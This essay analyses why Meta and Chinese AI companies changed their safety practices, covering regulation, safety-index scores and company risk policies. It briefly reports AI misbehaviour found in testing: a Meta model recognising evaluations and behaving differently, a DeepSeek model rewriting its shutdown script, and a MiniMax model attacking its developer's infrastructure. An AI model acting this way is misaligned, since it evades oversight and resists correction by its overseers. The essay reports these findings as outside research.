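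The essay is also imperfect evidence of what he believes, because his stated view that AI should primarily serve individuals, rather than companies or governments, suits a business that already reaches billions of people. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay's 6,542 words and no mention of advertising, though that omission proves little.

The belief account explains the change better if it points to Wang's influence. Before joining Meta, he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on deterring rivals and keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, partly by guarding model weights. Under upper echelons theory, a new member of the top team should affect what the company does, and Meta withheld the weights of its flagship model within a year of his arrival. But Zuckerberg hired him to help Meta catch up after Llama 4 had fallen behind, so competition was partly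 why Meta brought in the person whose beliefs may have changed the policy.

Investors probably didn't force the change. Meta has lost more than $70 billion on virtual reality and related products since 2020 despite shareholders' complaints, so Zuckerberg can ignore them. Investors also didn't seem to dislike openness, since Meta's shares rose after it announced the August releases, according to International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026). The pressure came from rivals' models, and Zuckerberg could have resisted it by accepting some loss. Changed circumstances explain Meta's reversal better than changed beliefs about danger do, but a founder who cared less about being first might have kept giving away his best model.

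### Why Meta's safety rating improved

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index partly because other companies declined. xAI and Z.ai, which had both ranked ahead of Meta, fell behind it, so Meta would have placed fourth even if its own grade had not risen from D to D+.

Meta did improve slightly. Reviewers credited it with more testing by its own staff and outsiders, rewards for people who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe, and a safety framework that described in more detail how a disaster might happen. But they thought the framework did too little about chemical and biological risks. The Future of Life Institute reports that the reviewers also noticed a change in attitude towards the risks of advanced AI after the leadership reshuffle.

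Regulation is the most likely reason for Meta's fuller framework. California's law took effect in January 2026, European regulators were due to start enforcing their rules on general-purpose models that August, and all five companies with published frameworks updated them as these deadlines approached. Meta is less likely to have acted on its own initiative, because in July 2025 it had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed.

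The law explains the outside testing less well. California requires large developers to disclose how far they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested a nearly finished version of Muse Spark for Meta before the launch. The model recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta's own follow-up found early signs that this affected the model's behaviour in a few alignment tests. The company published both findings but decided they were no reason to delay the launch.

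OpenAI and Anthropic had used Apollo before, and Meta had recruited heavily from both companies and from Google DeepMind, so imitation and professional habits probably played a part. Wang's concern about misuse may have too. The reviewers' remark about the reshuffle fits either explanation, because Wang and many of the new researchers arrived within a few months of each other. Either explanation could be true even if Zuckerberg had not become more afraid.

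One criticism in the index was that Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases. A month after the index came out, Zuckerberg promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He wrote that nobody, himself included, should be the "sole decision-maker" on how companies deploy superintelligence. But he has enough votes to replace those directors, so the promise will constrain him only as long as he wants it to.

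## Chinese companies under state regulation

A company in China needs government approval before it launches a chatbot, whereas Meta can normally launch one in the United States without it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI all answer to the same regulators, so they face strong coercive pressure. If regulation determines how companies handle safety, these four should handle it in much the same way, whatever their leaders believe.

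### What the rules require

The main Chinese rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion, which in practice means nearly any chatbot. Before launch, a company has to assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025.

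A national standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and at most 5 percent of a set it should answer. The second limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything political. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators rely on it when they decide on registrations. An English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, two of the companies that have to pass the test, among the drafters.

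Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Android Headlines reported that DeepSeek adopted visible labels, such as the words "AI-generated", and hidden technical markers.

These rules apply to public services, so a company can use a powerful new model internally without registering it. Publishing a model's weights is also not the same as running a service. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025) reports that researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba found the registration system opaque and thought its exemptions for open-source AI could be risky without proper monitoring.

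### Catastrophic risks in Chinese policy

Chinese officials take catastrophic AI risks seriously, at least in their policy documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers there have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee revised in September 2025, covers loss of human control, cyberattacks and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is only guidance.

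| Document | Catastrophic risks it covers | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | None by name | Yes |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | None | Yes |
| Generative AI standard, 2025 | None among its 31 listed risks | In practice, for registration |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | No |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | Not yet |

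AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the draft export controls would ban companies from exporting AI technology that generates malware and would restrict tools that help find software vulnerabilities. The courts may also make companies more careful, because a company that expects to defend itself in court has a reason to record what it tested. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which a provider of AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe a greater duty of care when their AI is more autonomous.

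The state pushes companies to grow as well as to be careful. After DeepSeek's R1 model impressed the world in early 2025, China's leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to use AI in critical infrastructure, according to a Carnegie Endowment study of Chinese AI policy (2025).

### Promises and a new policy at DeepSeek

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed AI safety commitments. They promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models could do and to set up teams responsible for security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the text very similar to the commitments companies had made seven months earlier at a summit in Seoul, where Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign.

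The AI Industry Alliance, which organised the commitments, works closely with a state research institute, so the signatures may not have been entirely voluntary. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments in 2025, so companies could apparently decline. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then.

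DeepSeek had no published safety framework when the AI Safety Index came out. On 3 December 2026, it released a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek will compare a new model with its rivals' models and put it in one of three tiers (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

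| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Matches or beats the best open-weight model, but not the leading closed ones | Safeguards, an analysis of "red lines" and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Matches or beats the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

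DeepSeek will test every model without its filters before releasing the weights. In November, the research group Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without filters and 12 percent of tests with them.

The tiers have the same weakness as American companies' competitor clauses. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 60 percent on a hacking test when the best open-weight model scores 33 percent. The DeepSeek model is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then releases the weights of a model that scores 81 percent, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, even though its hacking ability hasn't changed. DeepSeek could fairly reply that attackers would use the rival's model anyway.

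The policy also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of L3 models. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as security, law and product. Outside experts join only when needed. Liu also doubted whether companies would keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

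Much of the policy resembles existing rules. Its four risks are almost the same as the four "systemic risks" in the European Union's code of practice. China's 2023 research ethics rules require committees of at least seven people. The red lines refer to a framework by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Liang may also have become more worried about AI, but the document doesn't establish that, because a company that only wanted to satisfy European and Chinese regulators might have written much the same thing.

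### Moonshot's weaker hacker

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and reinforcement learning environments while preserving general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

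*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gave the previous model's score as 33 percent. Without the filtering, the score would therefore have risen by 57.5 points, and the filtering removed 9.5 of those, or about a sixth. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. However, Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and a model can improve enormously without doing that.

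In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called Moonshot's account of the reduction frank and unusual for a product launch. No known Chinese rule required the reduction. The government proposed its export controls only a week before the launch. That is too little time to filter the data, train a model and compare it with an unfiltered version, although Moonshot may have known about the controls in advance.

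Foreign criticism could have been a stronger influence. According to Forkast, British and American government testers reported on 23 July that Kimi K3's safeguards had failed to stop it from carrying out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot released K3's weights four days later anyway. Three months after that, under the same founder and domestic regulator, it weakened K3's successor before releasing it. Moonshot may have been responding to the testers, to the summer's break-ins by American companies' agents, or to its own model's improvement at hacking.

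The reduction probably did little harm to Moonshot's business, since it left intact the coding skills that most customers pay for. It is still the clearest case of a Chinese company limiting a dangerous ability before any known law required it.

### What the leaders have said

The belief explanation is hard to test in China because the companies' leaders have said little about catastrophic risks from AI. None of the four companies' leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

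Liang's two best-known interviews, from 2023 and 2024, are mostly about research, talent and why DeepSeek shares its models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that human-level AI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that improves itself. He presented this as an opportunity. The same month, Zhang Peng, who runs Z.ai, said that full superintelligence was unlikely by 2030, a forecast that doesn't address whether it would be dangerous.

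In January 2026, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, ended a talk in Beijing by quoting his company's model on whether people should keep building AI that might threaten humanity. The model answered that they should, because giving up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. Yang evidently knows the argument about extinction, but quoting a chatbot's answer reveals little about how likely he thinks extinction is.

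The most worried public remarks came from Chen Deli, a more junior figure and a researcher at DeepSeek, who told a conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society. He was mainly concerned about jobs.

A handful of remarks over three years is too little evidence to rank the four leaders by how worried they are. Chinese executives also have good reason to avoid alarming the public or contradicting official policy, so even a very worried one might say nothing.

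### Same regulator, different results

The three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index have the same regulator but not the same ratings.

| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, winter 2025 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Score, summer 2026 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Answered the 2026 survey | Yes | No | No |
| Signed at Seoul in 2024 | Yes | No | No |

In summer 2026, Z.ai scored 0.41 points higher than DeepSeek, a slightly larger lead than Anthropic had over OpenAI. All three Chinese companies have to follow the same national rules, so those rules can't explain the differences between their scores and can at most explain what the scores have in common.

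Leaders' beliefs don't explain the gap well either, at least not its change over time. Six months earlier, Z.ai led DeepSeek by only 0.10 points, and there is no sign that either leader changed his mind in between. Judging by the letter grades, about half of the summer gap comes from the current harms category, where DeepSeek did badly on safety benchmarks. In the winter edition, DeepSeek had been slightly ahead of Z.ai in this category. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the Future of Life Institute had chosen which companies to rate, so the poor results may come from an older model.

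Most of the remaining gap comes from safety frameworks. Neither company had one, but reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams. They also found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products. The Future of Life Institute listed no progress for DeepSeek.

Customers and foreign markets seem to explain these differences better. Z.ai and Alibaba both sell to businesses, which may ask who is responsible for safety. Both are also used to answering outsiders' questions because they are listed outside mainland China, Z.ai in Hong Kong and Alibaba in Hong Kong and New York. DeepSeek had fewer people to satisfy because it gave away its models and for years relied on money from Liang's hedge fund. In November 2026 it reportedly raised money from 31 investors, though Liang kept control, and it published its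 risk policy a few weeks later. The timing may be a coincidence, since the policy would have taken time to write.

Resources explain the scores less well, since Alibaba is much richer than Z.ai but their scores differ by 0.01. With only three companies to compare, any of these explanations could fit by chance, and Moonshot can't be added to the comparison because the index does not cover it.

The four companies' actions since the index came out vary even more. DeepSeek wrote a policy for deciding which weights to release, while Moonshot filtered its training data. A fifth company, MiniMax, left some abilities of its new M4 model out of the public version and offered them only to selected research institutions in China. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that M4 had broken published cryptographic schemes and attacked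 MiniMax's own infrastructure during testing.

Ma's article in Global Times, a state newspaper, quotes an expert who called the new restrictions "self-initiated". This claim is difficult to check because Chinese regulators can give companies instructions privately. DeepSeek and MiniMax announced their measures within days of each other, which could reflect a common instruction, but such an instruction would probably have produced more similar measures. The differences suggest that each company had some freedom to choose its response, even if the state had told them all to respond.

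### Safety work that the ratings miss

Defenders of Chinese companies can object that Western ratings give credit for published documents, while much of the safety work in China is done through the state and isn't made public.

The South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had evaluated frontier risks without publishing the results. Experts told Digitimes that official caution leads Chinese companies to keep such results to themselves, whereas American companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money. CAICT, a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. The newsletter ChinAI notes that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, so a reviewer could not have used them to grade a particular company.

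State agencies can also act quickly. When an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular in 2026, the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it safely, which got more than a million views on one social network. China's main AI standards body followed with draft guidance on installing, running and removing such agents, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI.

However, the index already makes some allowance for this. Its reviewers receive a briefing on Chinese law, and one of them, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing. Z.ai also used the survey to describe its private work.

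The missing work also mostly addresses other dangers. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China reports CAICT's own finding that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values. A new state-led benchmark announced in July 2026 addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. A chatbot that passes all of these Chinese tests could still help someone break into a power station.

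Tests of the models don't depend on what companies disclose. Concordia AI's shutdown test and the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 both found serious faults. If the companies' private work with the state had dealt with these dangers, the testers should have found fewer or less serious faults.

The objection is therefore partly right about the level of the Chinese companies' scores, but it doesn't explain the differences between them. If every company got an extra 0.5 points for the state's work, Z.ai would still be 0.41 points ahead of DeepSeek. The gap could close only if the state had done work with DeepSeek that it hadn't done with Z.ai, and there is no public sign of that.

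### No answer to the calls for a slowdown

No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly accepted or rejected the American leaders' calls for slower development, but officials and commentators have responded. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reported that two days after Amodei's September essay, a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The analysts the newspaper interviewed dismissed the calls as self-interested. DeepSeek's December policy restricts which weights it will release, but not how fast it develops new models.

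Amodei had made it hard for Chinese founders to agree with him. The same essay said that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and supported keeping advanced chips out of China. A founder who endorsed it would have been siding with a foreign rival against his own government and supporting limits on his own company's chip supply. Liang or Yang might privately welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone, but China's government would decide whether to take part.
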